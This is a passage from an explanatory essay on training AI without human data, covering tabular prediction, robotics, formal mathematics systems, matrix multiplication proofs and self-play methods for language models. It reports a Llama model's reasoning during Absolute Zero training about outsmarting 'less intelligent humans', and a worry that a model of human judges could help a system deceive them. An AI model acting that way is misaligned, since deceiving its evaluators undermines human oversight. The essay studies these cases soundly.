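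To make a table, the program first drew a random network of causes and effects. It then chose random formulas for how each quantity affected the others, passed random numbers through them and recorded some of the results as columns. TabPFN saw the complete rows D and had to predict the hidden value y in a new row x. Training minimised −log q(y | x, D), where q is the probability that TabPFN gave to the correct value. Because many mechanisms φ could have produced the same rows, the best possible prediction averages over them, giving more weight to those that fit:

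p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, φ) p(φ | D) dφ

TabPFN learned to approximate this average in a single pass. The method resembles domain randomisation, since a real table only has to look like another random draw. On tables with up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns, TabPFN generally predicted better than the leading conventional methods. For classification, it took 2.8 seconds to outperform an ensemble of those methods that had been tuned for four hours.

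TabPFN learned a general way of drawing conclusions from data in training, which doesn't require a model of humans. But a bank could still give it records of past borrowers and use it to predict which new ones will repay their loans. It would then be predicting human behaviour from information about people that it received only after training.

### Robots that started from human text

In robotics, general models trained on human data are now improving very quickly. According to Williams (2026), in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, Google researchers built the first vision-language-action model in 2023. They took a language model that could process images and trained it further on 130,000 robot demonstrations, so that it would turn an instruction and a camera image into movements. People usually record demonstrations by steering the robot through a task hundreds of times,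 according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*.

A model that already knows a lot may need fewer demonstrations. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) reports that one of Google DeepMind's models could adapt to a new two-armed robot with typically fewer than 200 examples. The company announced the next version in November 2026, in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026). A humanoid robot using it picked metal brackets out of bins on Mercedes-Benz production lines and placed them in order, with a success rate of 96%. But the company did not disclose how many trials this involved or how long they took, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 noted in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026).

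Some language models can now control robots without first becoming specialised robot models. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), each model controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints. It had five practice attempts at each of ten tasks and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It was then tested on ten new scenes per task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Astra succeeded in every attempt at playing a toy piano and fitting a part onto a moving cart. But across all models, only five dishes were placed in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine.

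Results on real robots are lower but rising. *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra completed 41.2% of attempts at 16 two-armed tasks in tests by the robotics company XDOF. GPT-6 Astra had completed 19.6% two months earlier. In a wider index of robot benchmarks, Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks general language models first and second, ahead of every dedicated robot model.

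Human data gives these systems breadth. A language model can work out that cleaning up a spill requires a rag, and that a placemat would be a poor substitute, without anyone building spills into a simulator. But these systems are still slow. Williams found that GPT-6 Astra had to pause for seconds at a time between movements. A racing drone flying at 100 kilometres per hour would travel about 28 metres in each second of such a pause.

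The two approaches also work together. In earlier tests by Anthropic, language models mostly failed when they controlled a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller that could already move the robot. Engineers often train such controllers in simulators. Williams also expects roboticists to use Astra to create simulated environments. This would make training without demonstrations cheaper, but would add a new dependence on human text.

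### Whether a simulator can contain enough of the world

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, agrees that relying on human knowledge eventually holds AI back, but doubts that simulators are the answer. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed describe what they call the big world hypothesis. The world is vastly more complex than any agent, partly because it contains many other agents, and "any simulation of it is microscopic". A simulator will leave out things that matter, such as wear in a particular robot's motors. If this is right, it is a problem for David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo Zero and now plans to build superintelligence in simulation.

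One reply is that a simulator only has to include what the task depends on. *Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) describes an image as a function o(x, e) of relevant facts x, such as an object's position, and irrelevant facts e, such as its texture. If the correct answer doesn't depend on e, training with random values of e teaches the network to ignore it. The simulator therefore has to model x accurately but only has to vary e. Swift beat the champions even though its simulator left out almost everything in the world.

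However, somebody has to know in advance what is relevant. Swift's vision system relied on the track looking as it had in training, so a change in the lighting could make it fail. The interviewer asked Sutton and Javed about self-driving cars, a harder case for their position because some companies train them mainly in simulation. Javed replied that large teams of engineers had to build those simulators, find where they differed from reality and fix them. This objection concerns the method's cost and reach more than its results, since the cars do drive. It becomes more serious as the range of tasks grows, because a general assistant would need a simulator of nearly everything.

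Sutton gave his interviewers' thoughts as an example of something nobody can simulate. Human minds have no equations comparable to the aerodynamics used for Swift, and 50 seconds of measurement would not correct a bad guess about them. Javed would prefer agents to learn their own simulators from experience and keep correcting them, much as MuZero learned to predict the effects of its moves. This would remove the engineers from the process, but it would also remove the designers' control over what the agent learns. An agent that learned this way among people would have strong reason to model them.

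## Learning mathematics from a proof checker

A proof checker's rules are exact, so learning mathematics from one avoids the main weakness of simulators. Theorems also aren't about people, so mathematics should be able to do without human data if any useful field can.

### How a checker rewards a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. A proof on paper leaves out steps that readers can fill in, but in Lean every step must follow from a rule, an assumption or an earlier theorem, and a program checks that it does. During training, the reward can be 1 for a complete proof that the checker accepts and 0 for anything else.

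A proof checker provides an outcome reward that also covers the reasoning. A model that gives only a numerical answer may reach it through a lucky mistake, but a complete formal proof can't contain a faulty step. *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (Poesia, Broman and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called Minimo that learned from this kind of reward. One of the theorems it proved is (a + 1) + b = (a + b) + 1.

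This is obvious to a person, but Minimo started with only two rules for addition. If S(n) stands for the number after n, the rules are:

Rule 1: a + 0 = a

Rule 2: a + S(b) = S(a + b)

The theorem becomes S(a) + b = S(a + b). The proof uses induction, which means proving the statement for b = 0 and proving that if it holds for b = n, it also holds for b = S(n). The table gives a shortened proof with one mistake added.

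| Move | Response | What remains to prove |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use induction on b | Accepted | S(a) + 0 = S(a + 0), and the step from n to S(n) |
| 2. Apply rule 1 to both sides of the first goal | Accepted | Only the step: assuming S(a) + n = S(a + n), prove S(a) + S(n) = S(a + S(n)) |
| 3. Use rule 2 to turn S(a) + S(n) into S(a + S(n)) | Rejected | The same goal |
| 4. Use rule 2 to turn S(a) + S(n) into S(S(a) + n) | Accepted | S(S(a) + n) = S(a + S(n)) |
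| 5. Use the assumption to replace S(a) + n with S(a + n) | Accepted | S(S(a + n)) = S(a + S(n)) |
| 6. Use rule 2 to turn a + S(n) into S(a + n) | Accepted | Nothing |

The third move fails because rule 2 can take an S out of the second number but not the first. A hurried person might accept the move, even though it assumes the theorem being proved.

The checker accepts any valid move, even if it isn't useful. It would also have allowed induction on a, but this leads to the goal S(0) + b = S(0 + b), where neither rule applies. The second half of Minimo's proof took 12 steps, compared with seven in a version written by a person, and one of the 12 showed only that an expression equals itself. A system has to learn which valid moves are useful from the attempts that end in complete proofs.

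### Starting from the axioms

Every game of Go starts from an empty board, but every proof starts from a statement that someone or something has to choose. Minimo generated its own statements, so its training needed only the axioms of a subject and a proof checker. Poesia and colleagues tried it on propositional logic, arithmetic and group theory, using a small checker called Peano, whose rules are essentially a subset of Lean's.

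Minimo's neural network had about 8.5 million weights, all random at first. In each of five rounds, it wrote 200 conjectures, searched for proofs and trained on the results. A random network would write gibberish, so another program listed the symbols that could legally come next at each point, and the network chose among them. The conjectures therefore made sense, though many were false. Minimo looked for proofs with a tree search like AlphaZero's, and at first it proved only 10–20% of its conjectures.

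The failed searches were also useful. An attempt to prove 2 + 1 = 0 may prove along the way that 2 + 1 = 3. Minimo kept these results and trained on them as if they had been the goal, which gave it hundreds of extra theorems. Without this technique, its conjectures stopped getting harder, and many of those in arithmetic ended in 0 = 0 after a list of unnecessary assumptions.

Minimo also needed to know which conjectures were hard. It measured this by how unlikely its network considered the proof:

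difficulty = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_k)

Here p₁ to p_k are the probabilities that the network gave to the k steps of the proof. A three-step proof with a probability of 0.5 at each step has a difficulty of about 2.08. If training raises each probability to 0.9, the difficulty drops to 0.32. The training procedure labelled the hardest tenth of the conjectures in each batch "hard", and the network learned to write more hard conjectures. As the network improved, the old conjectures became easier, so it had to find new ones that were still hard.

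In group theory, the average proof of a generated conjecture grew from 2.67 steps to 5, and the longest from 4 steps to 9. Minimo also got better at proving theorems it had never trained on, which people had chosen from a logic textbook and a teaching game about the natural numbers. Only the final version could prove the theorem in the table.

That is still elementary mathematics. Minimo never added its theorems to its list of rules, so it had to begin every proof from the axioms. Proofs that can't use earlier results may be exponentially longer, so the search soon becomes hopeless. Minimo mostly made its conjectures harder by making them longer. In group theory, the conjecture with the longest proof was true but of no use to mathematicians: if e = (g⁻¹)², then e² = e(e(e((g⁻¹)²))), where e is the element that leaves every other element unchanged.

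Minimo's main experiments took 288 hours of GPU time in total, which is very little for AI training, so the results don't show how far a larger system could get from the axioms alone.

### Adding human rules, problems and text

AlphaGeometry got much further in a single subject, with more human mathematics built in. Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, combined a neural network with a deduction engine, a conventional program that applies human-written rules of geometry and algebra. The engine quickly finds what these rules imply about a figure, but it can't add anything to the figure.

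Many proofs need such an addition. Suppose a triangle ABC has two equal sides, AB and AC, and the task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. One way is to add the midpoint D of BC. The triangles ABD and ACD then have three matching sides, so their angles at B and C are equal. AlphaGeometry's network generated points to add, and the engine tried the proof again after each one.

To train the network, the team generated almost a billion random sets of starting conditions and used the engine to deduce what followed from them. A program then traced each conclusion back to the facts it depended on. Some proofs used a point that wasn't needed to state the conclusion. The team moved the construction of that point from the problem into the proof, so that the proof became an example of adding a useful point. This process produced 100 million theorems, about 9 million of which needed added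 points. The network was designed as a language model, but it was trained from scratch on these proofs, without any ordinary human writing.

Trinh and colleagues tested it on 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students.

| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Wu's method, the previous best | 10 |
| Deduction engine alone | 14 |
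| Engine with points suggested by GPT-4 | 15 |
| Engine with human-written rules of thumb for adding points | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

Judging by results with the same engine, the network learned more about adding points from artificial examples than people had written down. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, had learned from a great deal of human text but helped the engine solve only one more problem, though current language models are far better at mathematics.

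AlphaGeometry's success depended on an engine that could produce good theorems from random starting points. Its specialised language could express 75% of the olympiad geometry problems the team considered. It could not express geometry problems about inequalities or counting arrangements, or anything outside geometry.

For algebra and number theory, DeepMind used much more human material. Its AlphaProof combined a language model pretrained on text and code with AlphaZero's learning method. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that its Gemini model translated about a million human problems into Lean. AlphaProof then tried to prove or disprove the translated statements and learned from the proofs it found. Even a faulty translation could be useful, because it still gave AlphaProof a definite statement to settle.

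The table compares what people supplied to the three systems.

| Human material | System | What it contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Axioms and a checker | Minimo | A definition of a valid proof |
| Deduction rules and a list of geometric constructions | AlphaGeometry | An unlimited supply of theorems with proofs |
| Pretraining on text and code | AlphaProof | Plausible next steps, in a language where a step can contain almost any formula |
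| A million problems | AlphaProof | Worthwhile practice at many levels of difficulty |
| Mathlib, a library that volunteers wrote in Lean | AlphaProof | Definitions and theorems to build on, which Minimo lacked |

Google DeepMind credits Mathlib's contributors with making AlphaProof possible, but its announcement gives no scores for versions without one of these ingredients. Axios' *Google DeepMind AI becoming a math whiz* (2024) describes AlphaProof as teaching itself "without human intervention". This fits its practice in Lean, but the model had already learned from human text, and its practice problems came from people.

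At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. An improved AlphaGeometry solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. People had translated the problems into formal language by hand. Some solutions took up to three days, while contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems, and Nature Asia (2025) reports that AlphaProof's developers acknowledged limits on other kinds of difficult problem.

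Later systems soon passed this level. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) lists two Lean agents that each solved all 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam competition, a very hard contest for university students. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus has resolved long-standing open research problems with computer-checked proofs, according to Aarhus University's *Aarhus mathematician co-authors Google DeepMind breakthrough on machine-verified proofs of open problems*.

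### Choosing what to prove

Someone has already decided that a contest problem is worth solving, but research mathematicians have to decide for themselves which problems are. A proof checker can't help with this, because it accepts a proof of Minimo's conjecture about e² just as it accepts a proof of a famous theorem.

Poesia and colleagues consider the choice of goal the crucial difference between mathematics and board games. The rules of Go determine both the legal moves and the goal, whereas the rules of mathematics determine what counts as a proof but not which theorem to prove. Minimo searched for statements that were hard but provable, and the ones it found were long-winded.

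A better measure doesn't have to come from human data. A system could, for example, keep theorems that shorten many later proofs or generalise earlier results. AlphaGeometry accidentally proved a more general version of a problem from the 2004 IMO. Tracing back through the proof showed that one of the conditions in the translated problem was unnecessary.

But a measure like this identifies only theorems that matter to the rest of the system's own mathematics. It would not lead the system to equations that engineers need to solve, or to a question that human mathematicians have worked on for fifty years. Someone would have to supply those, either as individual problems or through text.

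### Matrix multiplication as a game and as a theorem

Two AI systems, one trained without human examples and one that almost certainly learned from human text, have both made progress on matrix multiplication. A matrix is a table of numbers, and the textbook method for multiplying two 2 × 2 matrices takes eight multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a method that takes seven. Larger matrices can be divided into blocks, and the blocks into smaller blocks, so the saving compounds. In general, if a scheme multiplies n × n matrices with R multiplications, the cost for much larger N × N matrices grows as

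N^(log_n R)

The textbook method gives N³ and Strassen's gives about N^2.81. Mathematicians write ω for the smallest exponent that any method can approach. It can't be below 2, because the answer has N² entries to fill in.

AlphaTensor looked for better schemes by playing a game. Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, represented the problem as a three-dimensional table T of zeros and ones. The table records which pairs of entries from the two matrices contribute to each entry of the answer. A move consists of three lists of small whole numbers, u, v and w. The first two specify one multiplication, such as (a₁ + a₄)(b₁ + b₄), and the third specifies where to use the result. The program then subtracts the effect of the move:

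T ← T − u ⊗ v ⊗ w

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every combination of one entry from each list, which gives another three-dimensional table. Once T contains only zeros, the moves form a correct scheme. Each move subtracts one point from the score, so the scheme with the fewest multiplications scores highest. As with a proof checker, the result is exact and nobody has to judge it.

Most of the interesting cases have more than 10¹² possible moves, so AlphaTensor used a version of AlphaZero that samples moves instead of considering them all. It also trained on artificial examples. Finding the moves that reduce a given table to zero is very hard, but adding up the effects of randomly chosen moves is easy and produces a table with a known solution. AlphaGeometry's training data relied on a similar shortcut.

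AlphaTensor had no human schemes to imitate. It rediscovered Strassen's method and improved on the best known schemes for several matrix sizes. Its scheme for multiplying a 4 × 5 matrix by a 5 × 5 matrix uses 76 multiplications instead of 80. For 4 × 4 matrices in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0, its scheme uses 47, compared with 49 for Strassen's method applied twice. When the team rewarded it for shorter running time, it found schemes that ran faster than human-designed ones on the same hardware.

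However, its game covered only half of the theoretical question. A finished game proves that a certain number of multiplications is enough, but finding ω also requires proving that no method can use fewer, which no sequence of moves can do.

In November 2026, an OpenAI model proved that ω, the exponent of matrix multiplication, is exactly 9/4. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes the two stages of the proof. In early October, OpenAI released a proof that 9/4 was achievable over the complex numbers, using a theory Strassen had developed. Human researchers soon found their own proofs and extended the result to other number systems, and *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) explains the method for other specialists. Then, on 24 November, a 111-page paper proved that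 no method can do better.

The second proof works by contradiction. It assumes that some method beats 9/4, then uses that method to repeatedly compress a type of network that tests whether all the words in a list are different. A separate theorem limits how far such networks can be compressed. Repeated compression would eventually pass this limit, so the faster method can't exist.

The next table shows how much the cost of each method grows when the width and height of very large matrices double.

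| Method | Exponent | Cost grows by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 3 | 8 |
| Strassen, 1969 | 2.81 | 7 |
| AlphaTensor's 4 × 4 scheme, modulo 2 | 2.78 | 6.9 |
| Best result by 2024 | 2.37 | 5.2 |
| The limit that OpenAI's model proved | 2.25 | 4.8 |

AlphaTensor was designed to find schemes for small matrices that computers could use, which helps explain why its exponent is well above the best theoretical one. The 9/4 theorem makes no difference to practical computing. But OpenAI's model connected matrix multiplication to a seemingly unrelated problem about lists, whereas AlphaTensor could only play the game its designers had set up.

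The proof checker was still important. OpenAI published a Lean proof that the exponent is 9/4, along with a short file containing the theorem statement so that people can confirm the right theorem was proved. By 5 December, Go Check Yourself had rebuilt the proof and run it through two separate checking programs (*GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge*, 2026). OpenAI's work outside Lean has been less reliable. Maier notes that in October the company withdrew three unformalised papers in algebraic geometry because of a sign error.

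Even so, the checker didn't show how significant the paper's results were. On the way to its main theorem, the model proved that the computation needed to test whether all the items in a list are different must grow faster than the length of the list. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this settled a question about circuits that had been open since the 1970s. Nobody at OpenAI noticed, and two outside mathematicians discovered it when they read the proof.

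OpenAI has not named the model. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) cites the collection of papers as the work of "an OpenAI model", and Faisal adds only that the model is internal and unreleased. What data it trained on and how much of its training used Lean are therefore unknown. But it almost certainly learned from human text, because it wrote a long paper in English that builds on decades of specialist work, and a network trained only on axioms would not know English or that anyone had asked about ω.

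### The price of leaving out human text

These comparisons are less controlled than the one in StarCraft II, where DeepMind removed the human data and kept the rest of the system the same. Minimo, AlphaProof and OpenAI's model also differ in computing budget, subject and date. Poesia and colleagues think a system like Minimo might discover deep theories if it could build a library of its own theorems and pick out the relevant ones. They think only computing power would limit it after that. Minimo was too small to test this.

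Systems trained without human examples lost little capability when people had already turned the problem into a compact game. AlphaGeometry and AlphaTensor both beat earlier methods that relied on human strategies. But designing those games took a lot of human mathematics, and the next problem would need a new game. A model trained on the mathematical literature already has many such reformulations and can combine them, as in the step from matrices to lists. A system without the literature would have to reinvent them using a checker that confirms theorems but gives no guidance on what to prove next.

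Training without human data therefore seems to limit capability in research mathematics a great deal. Starting from the axioms, Minimo got as far as textbook exercises, while systems that use human material are solving open problems.

As a compromise, a developer could train only on mathematical writing, which Hubinger's definition of STEM AI would allow. Formal proofs contain very little about people, but they are scarce. In 2024, Poesia and colleagues reported that one of the largest collections was about 500 megabytes, compared with terabytes of publicly available Python code. To get much more data, the developer would have to add ordinary papers and textbooks, in which authors explain their motives, anticipate misunderstandings and try to convince their readers.

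## Language models that generate their own training data

When suitable human data is scarce, developers can have a language model generate training data. Since 2025, several teams have described this training as using "zero data", but the phrase covers two different methods. Most of these teams use zero-data post-training, which starts from a model pretrained on human text. A newer method starts from random weights and never trains on human text. The difference matters for safety because only the newer method could produce a system that begins its work knowing nothing about people.

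### A model that sets its own programming problems

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained language models to invent programming problems and then solve them. The same model does both, and a Python interpreter checks the results, much as Lean checks proofs.

Each problem consists of a program, an input and the output the program produces. The model has to supply whichever part is missing. For example, the program might add up the even numbers in a list.

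| Task | What the model sees | What it must produce |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the output | The program and the input [3, 4, 6] | 10 |
| Find an input | The program and the output 10 | Any list that gives 10, such as [10] |
| Write the program | Several inputs with their outputs, and a short description | A program that also works on hidden inputs |

To create a problem of the first two types, the model looks at a few of its earlier problems, then writes a new program and an input. The computer runs the program and rejects it if it crashes, uses forbidden software packages or gives different outputs on two runs. Otherwise, the computer records the output as part of the problem. The model then attempts the problem several times, and the computer checks each attempt by running the code.

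The model receives a reward of 1 for a correct solution. Its reward for proposing the problem depends on r̄, the share of attempts that succeeded:

r_propose = 1 − r̄ if 0 < r̄ < 1, and 0 if r̄ = 0 or r̄ = 1

The model gets a reward of 0.5 for proposing a problem that it solves half the time, and 0.9 for one that it solves in one attempt out of ten. The formula gives the highest rewards for problems the model almost always fails, although Zhao and colleagues say it favours moderately difficult ones. The model gets no reward for proposing problems it never solves.

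The main experiments used seven-billion-weight versions of Qwen2.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The table compares the coding version with earlier models of the same size and family, which were trained on problems that people selected. The scores are averages over three coding and six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Selected problems | Coding | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
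| Qwen2.5 Coder before the extra training | None | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| The same model after Absolute Zero | None | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| Best earlier model for coding | 12,000 | 61.3 | 33.5 | 47.4 |
| Best earlier model overall | 57,000 | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| Best earlier model for mathematics | 484,000 | 37.2 | 45.8 | 41.5 |

Absolute Zero raised its model's mathematics score by 15.2 points even though the model had practised only on code. Training on human-written problems still improved mathematics more, but models trained this way often gained little at coding.

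### Replacing the checker with a vote

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, tried to do without a checker. They made two copies of a pretrained model and trained one, the Challenger, to write mathematics problems for the other, the Solver. The Solver answers each problem ten times, and its most common answer counts as correct. If p̂ is the share of the ten answers that agree with this one, the Challenger's reward is

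r = 1 − 2|p̂ − ½|

minus a penalty for problems that resemble others in the same batch. The reward is highest when half of the answers agree and falls to zero when they all do. The Solver then trains on problems where between three and seven answers agreed, because very low agreement often means that the problem is ambiguous.

The next table shows results for a model with four billion weights. Huang and colleagues used a stronger model to estimate how many of the majority answers were right.

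| Round | Solver's mathematics score | Majority answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.6 | – |
| 1 | 48.1 | 71% |
| 2 | 48.4 | 56% |
| 3 | 49.1 | 49% |
| 4 | 46.5 | 42% |

As the problems became harder, the majority answer was wrong more often. A separate check graded by GPT-4o found higher accuracy in the first three rounds, but it also fell, from 79% to 63%. The Solver was still improving in round three, when about half of its answer key was wrong, but got worse after that.

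Wrong answers can't fully explain the decline, because the smallest model, with 0.6 billion weights, started to decline while 71% of its majority answers were right. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model that trains only on its own output gradually loses variety and exaggerates its biases. Larger models started to decline later. When one model both wrote and solved the problems, its score peaked after the first round, possibly because it was overconfident about problems it had written.

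AlphaGo Zero could train on its own games for 40 days because the rules of Go determined who won each one. Absolute Zero similarly checks its model's answers by running code. If a model instead learns from a majority vote among its own answers, it trains on the answer it already tends to give, even when that answer is wrong, so errors can build up from one round to the next.

Another way to get reliable answers is to decide them in advance. In *LONGZERO*, Wan and Chen (2026) trained models to answer questions about long documents. The model first writes a question, its answer and the supporting facts about an invented world, then spreads the facts across eight documents. It never has to work out the answer by reading its own long text. This training raised one model's average score on five benchmarks from 54.7 to 57.4, a slightly larger gain than it got from training on problems built from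 existing documents.

### Tasks without a right answer

None of these methods can grade a condolence letter or career advice. Two systems from 2026 were designed to extend zero-data post-training to such open-ended tasks.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, avoid grading altogether. One model writes a question q and a hint h, and a second model answers the question without seeing the hint. The system then calculates how much less likely the second model would have been to write that same answer if it had seen the hint:

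δ = (1/T) Σ [log p(aₜ | q, a₁…aₜ₋₁) − log p(aₜ | q, h, a₁…aₜ₋₁)]

Here a₁ to a_T are the pieces of the answer. If the hint cuts the probability of every piece from 0.5 to 0.25, δ is log 2, or about 0.69. The first model receives a higher reward for questions and hints with a large δ. The second model is trained to favor the answers it writes with a hint over those it writes without one, so that it eventually writes similar answers unaided.

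This raised scores by up to 3.74 points on AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended instruction following, and by 5.21 points on problems from a 2025 mathematics contest. But the method assumes that hints improve answers, and its mathematical guarantee depends on hinted answers usually being better. A misleading hint can also change an answer greatly, and nothing outside the two models would catch the mistake. Discarding the half of the answer pairs with the largest δ keeps training stable but doesn't test whether the remaining hints are right.

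The other system does use a judge. In *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026), a Judge model scores the answers, a Solver learns to score well, and a Challenger looks for questions on which the Solver scores badly. A fixed Judge would eventually hold the Solver back, so the Judge trains too. It would be circular to train it on its own opinions. Instead, the team gives it pairs of answers in which one should be better because of how the system produced it:

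- The Solver's answer should beat the Challenger's, because only the Solver has trained to answer questions.
- An answer that the system assembles after solving the parts of a question separately should beat one that the Solver writes in a single attempt.

J-Zero scored 4.2 points higher than competing methods on tasks with checkable answers and 8.0 points higher on open-ended ones. It kept improving for at least ten rounds, while the other methods got worse after two.

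For the Judge, however, Chu and colleagues used an existing reward model, a program trained to estimate how highly people would rate an answer. They note that quality in open-ended tasks is a matter of human preference. A Judge that does this job well is therefore a human model, specifically a model of human judges, and Kumar and Garrabrant worried that such a model could help a system fool those judges.

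### What pretraining contributes

All of these systems rely on what their models learned in pretraining. For example, R-Zero prompts its Challenger to act as an expert who sets competition problems, and to aim for a problem that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve. A network with random weights could not understand this prompt, let alone estimate what students find difficult.

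The pretrained models were already good at setting problems. When Zhao and colleagues trained a general-purpose Qwen model to solve problems but not to propose them, it scored 45.4 overall, compared with 46.8 for the full method. The gains also depended on the starting model. Qwen models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights improved by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points, but Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8 billion, improved by only 3.2. Training on self-generated problems seems to build on abilities from pretraining, although these experiments can't distinguish new skills from better use of old ones.

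Some teams have gone back to human text for new material. In *SPADE*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 30 billion weights to write practice environments as code, including the rules and the scoring. They found it critical to show the model documents from a pretraining collection while it designed these environments. They argue that a model that only questions itself can't set challenges beyond its own knowledge and tends to amplify its errors. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) adds a small number of human examples to R-Zero's cycle.

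The extra training doesn't remove what a model has learned about people either. While planning a difficult puzzle during Absolute Zero training, the Llama model wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues call this an "uh-oh moment". They report several cases of worrying reasoning from this model and conclude that such training still needs human oversight.

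The passage is weak evidence of a hostile goal, because the team's instructions asked for a puzzle that would challenge a "test subject" in an IQ test, and the model earned rewards for problems that were hard to solve. The passage is much better evidence that the model still had ideas about people. AlphaGo Zero also learned to beat opponents, but it could not have thought of them as less intelligent humans.

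### Pretraining on the output of programs

*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) leaves out human text from the start. This goes much further than data filtering, which removes only chosen topics from human text.

The system has two small neural networks that start from random weights. The generator writes computer programs, and the learner learns to predict their output one byte (a number from 0 to 255) at a time. The programs run on a universal Turing machine, a very simple computer that could carry out any computation given enough time and memory. In principle, the generator could therefore produce any pattern that a computer can.

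The programming language has eight basic instructions and ten shortcuts for common combinations. One program that the generator found was

+[.++]

The first plus sign adds 1 to a memory cell that starts at zero. The dot outputs the cell's value, and the next two plus signs add 2 to it. The brackets repeat these last two steps while the cell is not zero. The output is 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on, and the learner has to predict each number from those before it. Every string of instructions runs without an error, so even an untrained generator can produce data.

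Most random programs output nothing worth learning, so the generator needs a reward for finding better ones. Rewarding it for output that is hard to predict would fail, because random numbers are the hardest to predict and contain no pattern. Cowsik and colleagues instead reward output that would continue what the learner has recently been learning:

r = |⟨∇L(y), P ⊙ (θ_half − θ_now)⟩|

The gradient ∇L(y) describes how the learner's error on the output y depends on each of its weights. θ_now are the learner's current weights, and θ_half are its weights from halfway through the training so far. P adjusts for how far each weight normally moves in one training step. If the learner can already predict y, the gradient is close to zero and so is the reward. If y is noise, its gradient is mostly unrelated to how the weights have been changing, so the reward is also small. The reward is large when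 y is still difficult and learning it would change the weights in much the same way as recent training has.

Within 512 rounds, the generator found programs for the Fibonacci sequence (in which each number is the sum of the previous two) and for geometric, quadratic and cubic sequences. The team also drew 164 million programs at random and found only simple arithmetic sequences, such as the odd numbers.

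They then tested the learner on natural data that neither network had trained on. They measured its error in bits per byte, the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability the learner gave the correct next byte. An even guess among all 256 possible values has an error of 8 bits. The table gives results for learners with one million weights. The last column shows how many values an even guess would have to be among to have the same error as the self-play result.

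| Data | Training on random programs | Training by self-play | Same error as an even guess among |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 7.75 | 5.34 | 40 values |
| Program code in C | 7.92 | 4.16 | 18 values |
| Formal mathematical proofs | 7.39 | 3.38 | 10 values |
| Classical melodies | 7.09 | 2.20 | 5 values |
| Small photographs | 7.83 | 5.96 | 62 values |

The learner clearly gained something useful from the programs, and the choice of programs mattered a great deal. But guessing evenly among 40 characters shows little knowledge of English. A model that had learned English spelling could rule out nearly every character after a "q".

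### How the error falls with more computing

Larger learners and longer training reduced the error in a regular way. If C is the amount of computing, the results fit the formula

L(C) = E + A·C^(−α)

where E is a floor that the error approaches but never passes. For web text, α was 0.123, so ten times as much computing removed about 25% of the remaining gap above the floor. Earlier studies that trained directly on text found exponents between 0.048 and 0.099. For images and audio, self-play also had somewhat higher exponents than direct training, while for program code and formal proofs its exponents were lower.

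This doesn't mean that self-play would eventually catch up with ordinary pretraining, because its floor is higher. Cowsik and colleagues explain the difference by splitting the error into four parts:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D_c^β + C/D_u^γ

N is the size of the model, and A, B and C are constants. D_u is the amount of universal structure in the training data, meaning patterns such as repetition and nesting that occur in many kinds of data. D_c is the amount of contingent information, which is specific to our world, such as the vocabulary of English. Ordinary text supplies both, but self-play can increase only D_u, so the error from missing contingent information stays the same however long the training lasts. The formula is an interpretation of the results that the team has not tested separately, but it explains how self-play can improve about as fast as ordinary pretraining and still end up far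 behind.

All of the models had fewer than 25 million weights, about 280 times fewer than the main Absolute Zero models. Nobody knows whether the trend continues at larger sizes, and Cowsik and colleagues think continuing it may require a more expressive programming language. Natural data also had a small indirect role, because the team used the error on web text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate, although neither network trained on this data.

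### Patterns without facts

The learner's main achievement was working out new rules from examples. Cowsik and colleagues showed it several solved examples of a task and then an unsolved one, without changing its weights. After enough examples, it was almost always right at reversing strings, looking up values in a list of pairs, and tracking items added to and removed from a stack. Reversing strings requires flexible copying, and the other two tasks require a kind of short-term memory.

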